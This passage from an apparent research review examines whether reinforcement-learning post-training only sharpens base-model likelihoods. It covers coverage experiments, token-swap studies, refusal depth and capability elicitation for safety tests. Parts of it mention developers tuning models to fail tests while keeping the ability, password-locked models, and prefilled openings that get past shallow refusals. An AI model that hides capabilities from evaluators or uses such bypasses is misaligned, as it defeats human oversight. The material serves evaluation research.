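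As a control, Lin and colleagues rewarded agreement with the starting model's majority answer. The wrong answer's share then rose slightly to 30 percent, and pass@32 over all 512 held-out problems fell by 4.9 points. Training on the correct answers therefore did something other than reinforce the model's most common answer. The experiment used one random seed and a small, already instruction-tuned model. It also does not rule out sharpening at the sequence level, because raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power can make the most common answer less common if that answer is spread over many unlikely solutions.

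### How likely trained responses are under the base model

Several papers measure only the base-model likelihoods used in the slope test. Karan and Du took MATH500 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from their power sampler and from the GRPO-trained model, and computed each response's average log-likelihood per token under the original model. The GRPO responses cluster tightly at the highest likelihoods. The power samples are also likelier than the base model's ordinary responses, but they are more spread out than the GRPO responses. Karan and Du note that Yue and colleagues had reported a similar concentration.

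The histograms loosely support the rank claim, since the trained model mostly writes text that the base model finds likely. They cannot test the exact-power claim, because they omit the trained model's own probabilities. Histograms of total base log-likelihood for a single prompt could partially test it. If the claim holds, the ratio of trained to base responses at a base log-likelihood of $\ell$ should be proportional to $e^{(\alpha-1)\ell}$. The published histograms can't be used for this test because they pool 500 problems and divide the log-likelihoods by length.

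Such histograms can also fail to show the effect of a correctness reward. In the earlier example with two right and two wrong responses, that reward raised accuracy from 50 to 95 percent. The histogram would not have moved, because responses with a base probability of 0.40 held 80 percent of the total before and after. A correctness reward does shift the histogram upward wherever right responses are more likely than wrong ones, as they are on average on MATH500. Both explanations therefore predict an upward shift.

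Raising the base model's distribution to a power poorly explains why responses get longer during training. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues sampled responses that averaged 3,248 tokens from the base model and 6,504 from the trained one. If a response of the shorter length averages −0.3 nats per token, a response of the longer length must average about −0.15 to be equally likely. If the longer response is less likely than that, a power above 1 makes it even less likely relative to the shorter one. Karan and Du's GRPO model hardly lengthened its responses, so this objection applies to some training runs much more than others.

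GRPO may still favor likely responses among the correct ones. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied formal theorem proving, where a program can check every proof. Tomihari and Sato describe that paper's finding as a rank bias, meaning that GRPO preferentially reinforces high-probability solutions, so strongly that drawing more samples from the original model can work better than training. Sampling is one way this bias can arise. If two correct proofs have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01, a group of eight samples includes the first 83 percent of the time and the second 8 percent. The more common proof therefore gets far more updates, although the optimum for a correctness reward would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

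This directly supports the rank claim and explains how a reward that ignores likelihood can lead to sharpening. But the bias depends on how the model is trained. He, Fried and Welleck gave rare correct proofs a larger reward than common ones, which reduced the bias and improved results over a wide range of sample counts.

Training with random rewards gives more surprising support for the rank claim. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. The model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from abilities the model already had and from the way GRPO updates it.

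The researchers suspect the cause is GRPO's clipping rule, which stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20 percent, a token at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.85 can rise to 1. Random updates could then gradually strengthen behaviors that were already common, such as this model's use of Python code to work through problems. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. The result therefore shows that one model family already had a useful behavior that training could strengthen, but it is weak evidence about what correct rewards do in other models.

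*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that where an RLVR model and its base model differed most, the trained model's top token was usually already among the base model's leading candidates. But a response made of high-ranking tokens may still rank low as a whole. If 20 tokens in a response are each half as likely as the base model's most likely token at that position, the product of their probabilities is about a millionth of the product for the most likely tokens.

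### Coverage after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for the coverage claim comes from Yue and colleagues, who found that RLVR models beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but that the base models had overtaken them by 256 attempts. They also found that problems only the trained model solved made up between 0 and 1 percent of AIME 2024 and MATH500, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem (cited in *What Outcome RL Buys*, 2026). This second result is stronger evidence than the first, which compares only the total number of problems each model solved.

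Some of the crossings are uncertain. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* retested four of the checkpoints from Yue and colleagues on 1,000 mathematics problems. The three Qwen models led their base models by 14 to 15 points with one attempt and trailed them by about 2 points with 128. All four pairs of curves crossed, but only the 7B Qwen pair passed a test for a real crossing, and it no longer passed after a correction for testing many models.

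The limit on response length can also create or hide a crossing. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31 percent of the responses from one starting model and 12 percent from its trained version. The paper therefore ran a cleaner comparison with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with one model's training data.

| Trained model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Change in pass@128 (points) |
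|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 |

The losses for the two smaller models are statistically reliable, but the changes for the 7B models are not. All four started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the table shows coverage relative to those models, not to a base model. The same paper reports training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and drawing up to 4,096 responses to each of 3,000 problems. All four GRPO-trained models fell behind the original model at about 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning was ahead of it at every number of attempts.

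Training affected equally hard problems very differently. The starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Much of the loss at high $k$ came from the 2 to 3 percent of problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. Raising the starting model's distribution to a power could also cause this, because it favors a wrong answer concentrated in a few likely responses.

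The split also complicates another measure of sharpening. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found that RL stretched the log-odds of solving software-engineering problems by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, so easy problems gained more than hard ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* found factors of 1.24 and 1.81 for its two 1.5B models when it fitted one curve to all problems. When it allowed equally hard problems to respond differently, the factor fell below 1 for every pair of models, which means that on average training helped the hard problems too.

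An apparent gain in coverage after training may come from the prompt. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with a prompt that switched off its long reasoning mode. On 250 harder MATH problems, training raised pass@256 from 89.6 to 92.8 percent, but the untrained model also reached 92.8 percent with the mode switched back on. They also made 192 further attempts at each of 50 problems that the model had missed in its first 64. Training raised the share of these problems with at least one validly reasoned solution from 16 to 52 percent, while switching on the reasoning mode without training raised it to 50 percent. A test of coverage should therefore use the prompt that works best for the starting model.

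The coverage claim also fits factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL-trained models had a large lead on trivia questions at up to 64 attempts, but that the gap narrowed as the number approached 256. It concluded that RL mainly makes it easier to recall facts the model already stores but rarely produces. The stage at which RL begins may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to an unfinished pretraining checkpoint and improved both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after supervised fine-tuning looked like sharpening. The pass@32 gain shows that RL can improve accuracy without reducing coverage, but 32 attempts are too few to find the limits of the starting model.

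### Prolonged training and new skills

Mittal and colleagues point out that if RL's gains came mainly from sharpening, they would eventually level off at a limit set by the pretrained model. Longer training can test for that limit. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a distilled 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model beat its starting model over a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks that the starting model never solved. If the starting model failed those tasks because of a real limit and not because it had too few attempts, the coverage claim is false for them.

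This is the same ProRL model that lost 2.1 points at 128 attempts in the mathematics retest. The two results are compatible because the starting model already solved most of those competition problems given enough attempts, while unfamiliar puzzles left more room for improvement. In the retest on 542 programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, the ProRL model had higher pass@1 and no reliable loss at larger $k$. Prolonged training therefore seems able to extend coverage in some domains and slightly reduce it in others.

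The results are similarly mixed within a single task, chess. Shen and colleagues counted how often GRPO moved the correct move into the model's top three from a starting probability below 5 percent. These changes count against a strict rank claim, and they were more common on hard puzzles. But on hard puzzles training also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, and pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the starting model already preferred.

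Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a task to distinguish new skills from old ones. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model each function separately. They then used RL to train it on combinations of two functions, rewarding correct outputs. The model could handle combinations it had not seen in training, including some of more than two functions. Supervised training on the same data did not generalize in this way.

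The functions were invented, so the model can't have memorized their combinations during pretraining. This makes the result the clearest evidence that RL can teach a general procedure. It applies to the coverage claim, and only for a skill whose parts the model already had. It is also compatible with a loose version of the rank claim, because each step of a correct combination may have been likely on its own even when the model almost never produced the whole chain.

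## Token-replacement experiments and behaviors that reorder base-model likelihoods

If training improves a model by changing a few token choices per response, inserting those choices into the base model's text should reproduce most of the gain. Several groups tested this by having a base model and its trained version write a response together. Their results show where in a response the gain arises, which accuracy scores and pass@k curves do not show. Token choices can also be compared for behaviors outside mathematics, such as refusing a request, where training may promote replies that the base model would rarely give.

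### Replacing 4 percent of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues combined Qwen3-4B-Base with the version they had trained using GRPO. They drew 16 responses to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using this rule:

1. Both models read the prompt and the response so far, and each computes its next-token probabilities.
2. If the two models have the same top token, the base model draws the next token as usual, at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95.
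3. If their top tokens differ, the rule appends the trained model's top token.
4. Both models read the extended text, and the process repeats until the response ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

The top tokens differed at about 4 percent of positions, or roughly 250 times per response. The rule raised accuracy from the base model's 10.0 percent to 18.4 percent, and the trained model scored 19.3 percent. The rule recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training (95 percent interval 77 to 109). On MATH500 it recovered at least 86 percent for all three pairs of models, while power sampling had recovered 18 to 27 percent.

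Part of this success follows from the replacement rule itself. If the base model also took its top token wherever the two models agree, the result would be exactly the trained model's greedy response. The informative findings are that the models rarely disagree and that sampling randomly from the base model everywhere else does little harm. Each token taken from the trained model also affects everything the base model writes after it. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's length and nearly twice the base model's.

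Zhang and colleagues then tried simpler changes to find out which choices matter.

| Condition, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same opening, then the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Trained model's top token wherever the models differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
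| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

All 1,920 combined responses began with "Alright", usually in place of "To" or "Assistant". Forcing only that word and letting the base model write the rest recovered 35 percent of the gain. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave 11.6 percent, but the drop may be noise, because repeated runs of the base model alone varied by about two points.

After the same opening, the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). This gain could have come merely from replacing a random draw with a fixed choice. But using the base model's own top token at the same kind of position added only 1.5 points (third row of the table), so most of the later gain came from which token the trained model preferred.

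Zhang and colleagues used the "Wait" test to examine the popular explanation that training helps by making the model stop and check its work. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. When they forced the word whenever the base model started a section header right after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. When they instead inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, accuracy was 6.3 percent, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

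One problem, which involves counting the integer pairs that satisfy an equation, shows why placement matters. The solutions fall into two families that overlap, and the base model never accounted for the overlap in 16 attempts. In a response combining tokens from both models, the text had just added 51 and 67 to get 118. The base model's top token would have started a new section, but the trained model's top token, "Wait", was used instead. The base model then wrote most of the check, which found that one pair belonged to both families and gave the correct answer, 117. On a geometry problem, a "Wait" from the trained model led the response to question a false assumption, but the response kept it and got the answer wrong.

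Most replacements look much less meaningful. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had missed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, about three quarters were ordinary rewording, and only 2.6 percent were opening words, pause words or the prefix "Re". Nobody has established how many of the 250 replacements in a typical response were necessary.

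The base model's confidence predicts well where the trained model differs. Given one position from the tenth that training changed most and one from the rest, a classifier with access only to the base model ranked the first higher 97 to 98 percent of the time. Choosing the right token at those positions is much harder, and none of the fixed rules could do it.

### Coverage when both models write the response

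The combined procedure solved more problems than either model when each had 256 attempts.

| Qwen3 size | Base model, pass@256 | Trained model, pass@256 | Combined, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| 8B | 68.3 | 66.8 | 72.5 |

For the 4B pair, the combined procedure led the trained model by 6.1 points (interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (interval −0.3 to 10.7). The second interval includes zero, so there may be no real difference from the base model. A mixture that took 92 percent of its responses whole from the trained model and the rest from the base model matched the combined procedure at pass@1 but reached only 61.5 percent at pass@256.

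Greater variety may explain the combined procedure's higher score. Among 16 responses to a problem, the trained model produced an average of 3.2 different openings, the combined procedure 9.7 and the base model 15.6. Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not establish this as the cause. They also note that the comparison is between equal numbers of attempts, although the combined procedure runs both models for every token. The higher score does not prove that training created solutions unavailable to the base model, because the combined procedure generates text differently from either model. It does show that a trained model's own pass@256 can understate how useful its choices are on hard problems.

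### Swapping tokens in both directions

The reverse test replaces a trained model's token choices with the base model's. *Sparse but Critical* ran both tests on Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it. The first, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tight limits on each update. The second used DAPO, a GRPO variant that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and has no penalty for moving away from the base model.

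At each position, the researchers measured how much the two models' next-token distributions differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2. When this divergence exceeded a threshold, the other model drew the next token. They capped the number of swaps and raised the cap until accuracy reached roughly the other model's level. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

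| Exam and training | Trained model's tokens put into base text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → above 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → below 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → above 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → below 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → above 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → below 4 |
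| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5 → above 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32 → below 4.5 |

In both directions, accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token. The DAPO model gained more from training, and reproducing its gain took far more swaps. The reverse test is slightly harder to interpret because even a sensible token from another model can disrupt a solution. That may be why accuracy on AIME 2025 fell below the base model's.

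In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), replacing about 4 percent of the tokens, at points of strong disagreement, worked better than replacing a random quarter of the tokens or the first quarter of the response. With a Llama base model and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it took about 20 percent of the tokens to recover 91 percent of the gap in pass@8.

### Steering the base model without borrowing tokens

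In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let the base model choose every token and used the trained model only to influence it. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, by clustering the model's internal activity. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the base model's internal activity toward that behavior. During generation, whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which vector to apply.

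Three of the trained models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare on MATH500.

| Trained model | Training | Base accuracy | Steered base | Trained accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | example solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

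Steering recovered an average of 76 percent of the gap across four models trained only with reinforcement learning and three sets of mathematics problems, while acting on about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The average is high partly because it includes small models and easy problems. On the two sets of competition problems, steering recovered between 49 and 60 percent of the gap for the 7B and 32B models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 percent for distillation, but their published results produce that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average 8.5 percent.

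Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Their control tests support the claim about reinforcement learning. Random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28. The claim about distillation is less certain, because a poor result for distilled models could also mean that the method fails to find the right vectors, as the researchers acknowledge. The vectors are also learned from the trained model's text. Their success shows that a small intervention is enough to make the base model take these steps, though it might seldom take them by itself.

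### Openings that training makes more likely

Response openings give the clearest measurements of how training can reverse the base model's order. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that the base version of Qwen3-14B begins a solution with "To" 33 percent of the time and with "Alright," 4 percent of the time. After GRPO, the probability of "Alright," was 58 percent, so it must have overtaken "To". In Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning raised the probability of starting a new paragraph with "Okay" from 14 to 65 percent. Like other changes in the top token, these reversals alone do not rule out the exact-power claim.

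Supplying the opening reproduces much of the gain from training without training the model. When responses began with "Okay", the Olmo base model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the trained model. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it rose from 12 to 23 percent, about half the gain of the trained model, which reached 35 percent. The Qwen base model reached 30 percent on AIME 2024 with its opening supplied, slightly more than the 27 percent its GRPO version reached. None of the openings tested was effective for Llama-3.1-8B.

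Training seems to have promoted the useful opening that was easiest to find. "Okay" without a paragraph break before it ranked 542nd among the Olmo base model's possible first tokens, yet supplying it gave 75 percent accuracy. As the rank claim predicts, reinforcement learning instead strengthened the version with the paragraph break, which already had a probability of 14 percent.

The researchers also changed which openings the model associates with reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the later training data and retrained Olmo from an intermediate checkpoint. The retrained model scored 37 percent on MATH500 when its responses began with "Chicken", compared with 2 percent for the model trained without the edit. The probability of opening with "Okay" fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the retrained model still scored 38 percent when the researchers supplied that word.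 A later stage of training that raised this probability to 0.65 would make every response beginning with "Okay" over a million times as likely, without adding any mathematical skill.

Training can also tie the opening of a response to particular instructions. A version of Olmo-3-32B trained with GRPO scored 90 percent on MATH500 with its training prompt but 54 percent with different wording. Supplying the opening raised the score with the different wording to 92 percent.

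### Refusals

Safety training has to make refusals more likely than compliance on harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of the reply.

Base models can also refuse, depending on how the reply begins. The study of openings tested Olmo-3-7B's base version on 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model refused both unsafe requests and safe ones, such as how to stop a computer process. When it began with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay", the model first reasoned about the request, and only 0.2 percent of its replies to unsafe requests were harmful. With different punctuation and spacing, so that "Okay," came on the same line as the prompt, 42.4 percent were harmful.

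A search for high-probability openings found "I'm sorry" among others, so refusals are not necessarily rare in this base model. Its training data includes refusals, and base models trained on fewer of them may rank refusals lower.

A supplied refusal works only if nobody replaces it with another opening. Training can protect against this by making harmful text less likely later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly two training methods suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with a staged method, which also resisted attacks that supply the first tokens. No choice of opening could reproduce this protection, because it has to hold when someone else chooses the opening.

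### The assistant persona and formatting

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how far an assistant's style departs from the base model's preferences. They had chat models answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding, then looked up where the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, the token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The tokens below third place were mostly matters of style and caution:

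| Behavior | Tokens that often ranked below third in the base model |
|---|---|
| Assistant persona | "Hello", "Thank", "glad" |
| Refusals and warnings | "sorry", "cannot", "However" |
| Lists and structure | "Here", "including", "1" |

The facts in the answers, such as the name of a dog breed, usually consisted of tokens that the base model ranked first. The base and post-trained models differed most at the start of a reply and less as it went on.

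A prompt can reproduce much of this style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues gave base models fixed instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. On their benchmark, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. This is good evidence that the base models could already produce the style, although the models date from 2023 and developers now train assistants much more heavily.

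Example answers also help with formatting. When the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was told to put its final answer on the last line, the grader could find no answer in 94 percent of its responses to MATH500 problems, and accuracy was 0.5 percent. With four worked examples in the prompt instead, accuracy was 18.7 percent. The examples may also have helped with the mathematics, so better formatting may not explain the whole increase.

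The evidence that training reverses the order of obedient and disobedient replies is indirect. *When are likely answers right?* reports IFEval correlations that are negative for base models and weakly positive after post-training, but these correlations compare different prompts. A direct test would compare the probabilities that the base and post-trained models assign to an obedient and a disobedient reply to the same prompt. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test for formatting or the assistant persona.

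### Why few changed tokens can reorder whole responses

Many researchers take the small number of changed tokens as a sign that post-training is shallow. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) argues this about reinforcement learning. In four pairs of models, training changed the top token at 1 to 4 percent of positions. The new top token had an average rank of slightly over 2 in the base model and was almost always among its top five. An add-on with less than 0.5 percent of the model's parameters matched the trained model's accuracy after being trained to copy it on 100 problems.

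One of their experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because its result was guaranteed. They generated text greedily from the base model, replaced its token wherever the trained model preferred another, and matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This procedure always produces the trained model's own greedy response. In a better test, they replaced tokens only where the base model's next-token entropy was high. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of base and trained models, came close for another and clearly improved on the base model for the other two.

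Akgül and colleagues' best evidence comes from a method that replaces reinforcement learning. It collects a few hundred responses from the base model, keeps only the problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and trains on the positions where the model is uncertain, favoring tokens from correct responses. They report that it matches or beats full reinforcement learning on mathematics at roughly a thousandth of the cost. If so, the right choices are easy to learn for problems the base model can already sometimes solve.

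A shallow change in this sense can still reorder whole responses. The change in a response's log-likelihood is the sum of the changes at each token:

$$\log q(y) - \log p(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})} .$$

If the models agree at almost every position, nearly all the terms are close to zero, but one large term can outweigh the differences between responses. Suppose a base model begins its reply to some request with a refusal 2 percent of the time and complies otherwise. Training reverses these odds and changes nothing after the first token, so in a 200-token reply it changes one position, or 0.5 percent. Every refusal becomes 49 times as likely and every compliant reply one forty-ninth as likely. A compliant reply that was 1,000 times as likely as a particular refusal is now less than half as likely as that refusal.

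This trained model's log-likelihoods, plotted against the base model's, form two parallel lines of slope 1, as they do with a correctness reward. The line for refusals is 7.8 nats higher. The model has learned no new text, but it has reordered its replies in a way that raising the base model's probabilities to any power could not.

In mathematics, many small choices can add up in the same way. SimpleRL needed 38 token swaps on AIME 2024, and choosing between two plausible tokens at each of 38 positions allows about 275 billion combinations. The base model would rarely produce any particular combination, but many others also lead to a correct answer, since it solves 8 percent of these problems unaided. The large number of combinations is therefore not evidence that training went beyond the base model's coverage.

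The argument from few changed tokens also does not apply to all post-training. *Sparse but Critical* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions, starting from the same 32B model, and found that supervised fine-tuning changed far more token positions, spread over the whole response.

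## What base-model sampling shows about hidden capability and dangerous-capability tests

Capability elicitation is the effort to find the best a model can do, which may be much better than its first answer to a simple prompt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes several techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including better prompts, access to tools, and generating several responses and keeping the best. AISI cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

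Safety assessments depend on elicitation because many developers tie their precautions to what a model can do. For example, they test whether it could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards if it could. If testers miss an ability, the developer may release the model without those safeguards, and somebody else may find the ability later. METR (2024), an independent evaluation group, therefore advises testers to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, partly because people who steal the model or work for its developer can fine-tune it. METR also notes that a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

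### The argument from better decoding

Karan and Du conclude that base models can reason far better in a single attempt than they do with the usual sampling methods. If so, tests that use plain sampling understate what base models can do. Power sampling leaves the weights unchanged, so the model already had the ability to solve any problem it solves this way. A tester who draws one ordinary sample per task could place a model below a safety threshold that it would exceed with better decoding.

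Some thresholds are precise enough for this to matter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a compilation of developers' safety frameworks, quotes the AI company Magic's commitment to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests once a model exceeds 50 percent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The quoted passage does not specify a temperature or a number of attempts. In Arzhantsev and colleagues' experiments, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's score on this benchmark by 3.7 points, which would be enough to take a model at 47 percent just over the threshold.

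How much a test understates a model's ability depends on how the tester samples. Lowering the temperature takes no extra compute and gives much of power sampling's gain over plain sampling. On MATH500, a simple search for likely text gives most of the rest. A tester who already uses both has little to gain from power sampling. The argument also applies mainly to base models, whereas pre-release safety tests usually use post-trained ones. For a Qwen3-4B model tuned for reasoning, Ahmadi and colleagues found that ordinary sampling beat Power-SMC on four of five benchmarks.

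Part of a base model's low score may also have little to do with reasoning. METR calls failures "spurious" if they don't reflect a lack of ability and a small fix would remove them on almost any task. Examples include refusals, repetitive behavior and failure to follow simple formatting. METR tells testers to fix such failures and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. Following this advice would mean fixing a base model's answer format before testing its mathematical ability, which would probably remove some of power sampling's advantage.

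### Lower bounds and ceilings

If a model solves a task with any sampling method, it is capable of solving it, barring lucky guesses, memorized answers and grading errors. Failure with one method does not show that the model lacks the ability. A power-sampled score is therefore a lower bound on capability.

Power sampling can greatly underestimate what a model can do. It shifts probability toward responses that are already likely, so a correct answer becomes rarer if the model gives a wrong one a much higher probability. On AIME 2024, a tester who took the power-sampled score of Zhang and colleagues' 4B base model as the model's limit would have missed more than half of what one GRPO training run achieved. With the 8B model, power sampling scored lower than ordinary sampling on the same exam.

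Testers can guard against this by trying several methods and keeping the best, but choosing the best method and reporting its score on the same tasks inflates the result. For example, if a tester tries ten settings on 100 tasks, every setting has a true accuracy of 50 percent and the errors are independent, the best setting will score about 58 percent on average. To prevent this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends choosing settings on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. The network's members include the UK, the US and the EU.

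Drawing many samples gives a higher estimate of a model's capability than a single power sample, but it doesn't establish an upper limit. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 28 percent chance of failing all of 256 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. Other ways of generating text may also solve more problems. Zhang and colleagues combined token choices from the 4B base model and its trained version, and the combination solved more AIME problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did alone.

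Power sampling is also a poor way to find a model's hidden abilities. METR suggests checking a test procedure on a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model's weak answers are already likely, and sharpening would make them even more likely. Fine-tuning has a better chance of revealing the ability because it can change which answers are most likely.

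Sampling alone cannot establish a ceiling on a model's capability, however many samples are drawn. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that elicitation puts an upper bound on the risk from human attackers only if the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors may be more capable than all the lone terrorists likely to try, but not more capable than the open-source community. The comparison also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay the same. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving.

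### Who can use power sampling, and what it costs

The original power sampler needs the model's token probabilities and a way to restart a response from any point. Simpler methods need less access.

| Method | What the tester needs | Computation for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | control over the temperature | one sample |
| Majority vote | several responses with comparable final answers | N samples |
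| Best-of-N by likelihood | the probability of each token in the responses | N samples |
| Original power sampler | token probabilities and control over where to restart | about 9–12 times one sample for a short mathematics solution, at least 40 times for 3,072 tokens |
| Fine-tuning | the weights or a training service | one sample, after a training run |

Anyone with enough hardware can run all of these on a model with public weights. With a closed model, outsiders depend on what the developer's interface allows. An interface that gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step may be enough to estimate the per-step normalizers, because unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing at α = 4. If the twentieth token has probability 0.001 and all the remaining tokens share 0.05, the fourth powers of the remaining probabilities add up to at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The user must also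 be able to write the beginning of a response and have the model continue it.

Attackers who have the weights would probably prefer fine-tuning, because they only have to train once, whereas power sampling multiplies the compute needed for every answer. For a tester with a fixed set of a few hundred short questions, power sampling may still take less compute overall.

Long tasks are a bigger obstacle. By Karan and Du's estimate, with their block size and number of steps, power sampling would generate about 13,000 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a 1-million-token run. Longer blocks or purely local revisions would reduce this. But an agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools, also changes files and other parts of its environment. To restart from an earlier point, the tester would have to restore the environment to its state at that point. The short benchmark problems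 in the power-sampling experiments do not involve this difficulty.

### What official guidance asks for

The official guidance on decoding is mainly about disclosure. The International Network advises evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k. It warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests, and notes that pass@k, majority voting and average accuracy measure different things. The guidance builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, and leaves most agent-specific issues to other documents.

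The EU's rules are more demanding but less specific about decoding. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU AI Act in other ways. Developers who sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and at least matches the abilities of the relevant misusers. The code's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changing the amount of compute, but not temperature or power sampling. If the relevant misusers could obtain a model's weights, matching their abilities could include power sampling, although fine-tuning would usually be the more important test.

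Under the code, testers should also have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Where appropriate, they should have access to logits (the raw scores used to compute token probabilities) and to the model version with the fewest safety measures. That access would give them much of what they need for power sampling.

Sampling budgets have received more attention than decoding methods. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks became solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated how long a task, measured in skilled human time, a model could complete with an 80 percent success rate. For one recent model, this estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of performance against compute, and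 treats the last score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising.

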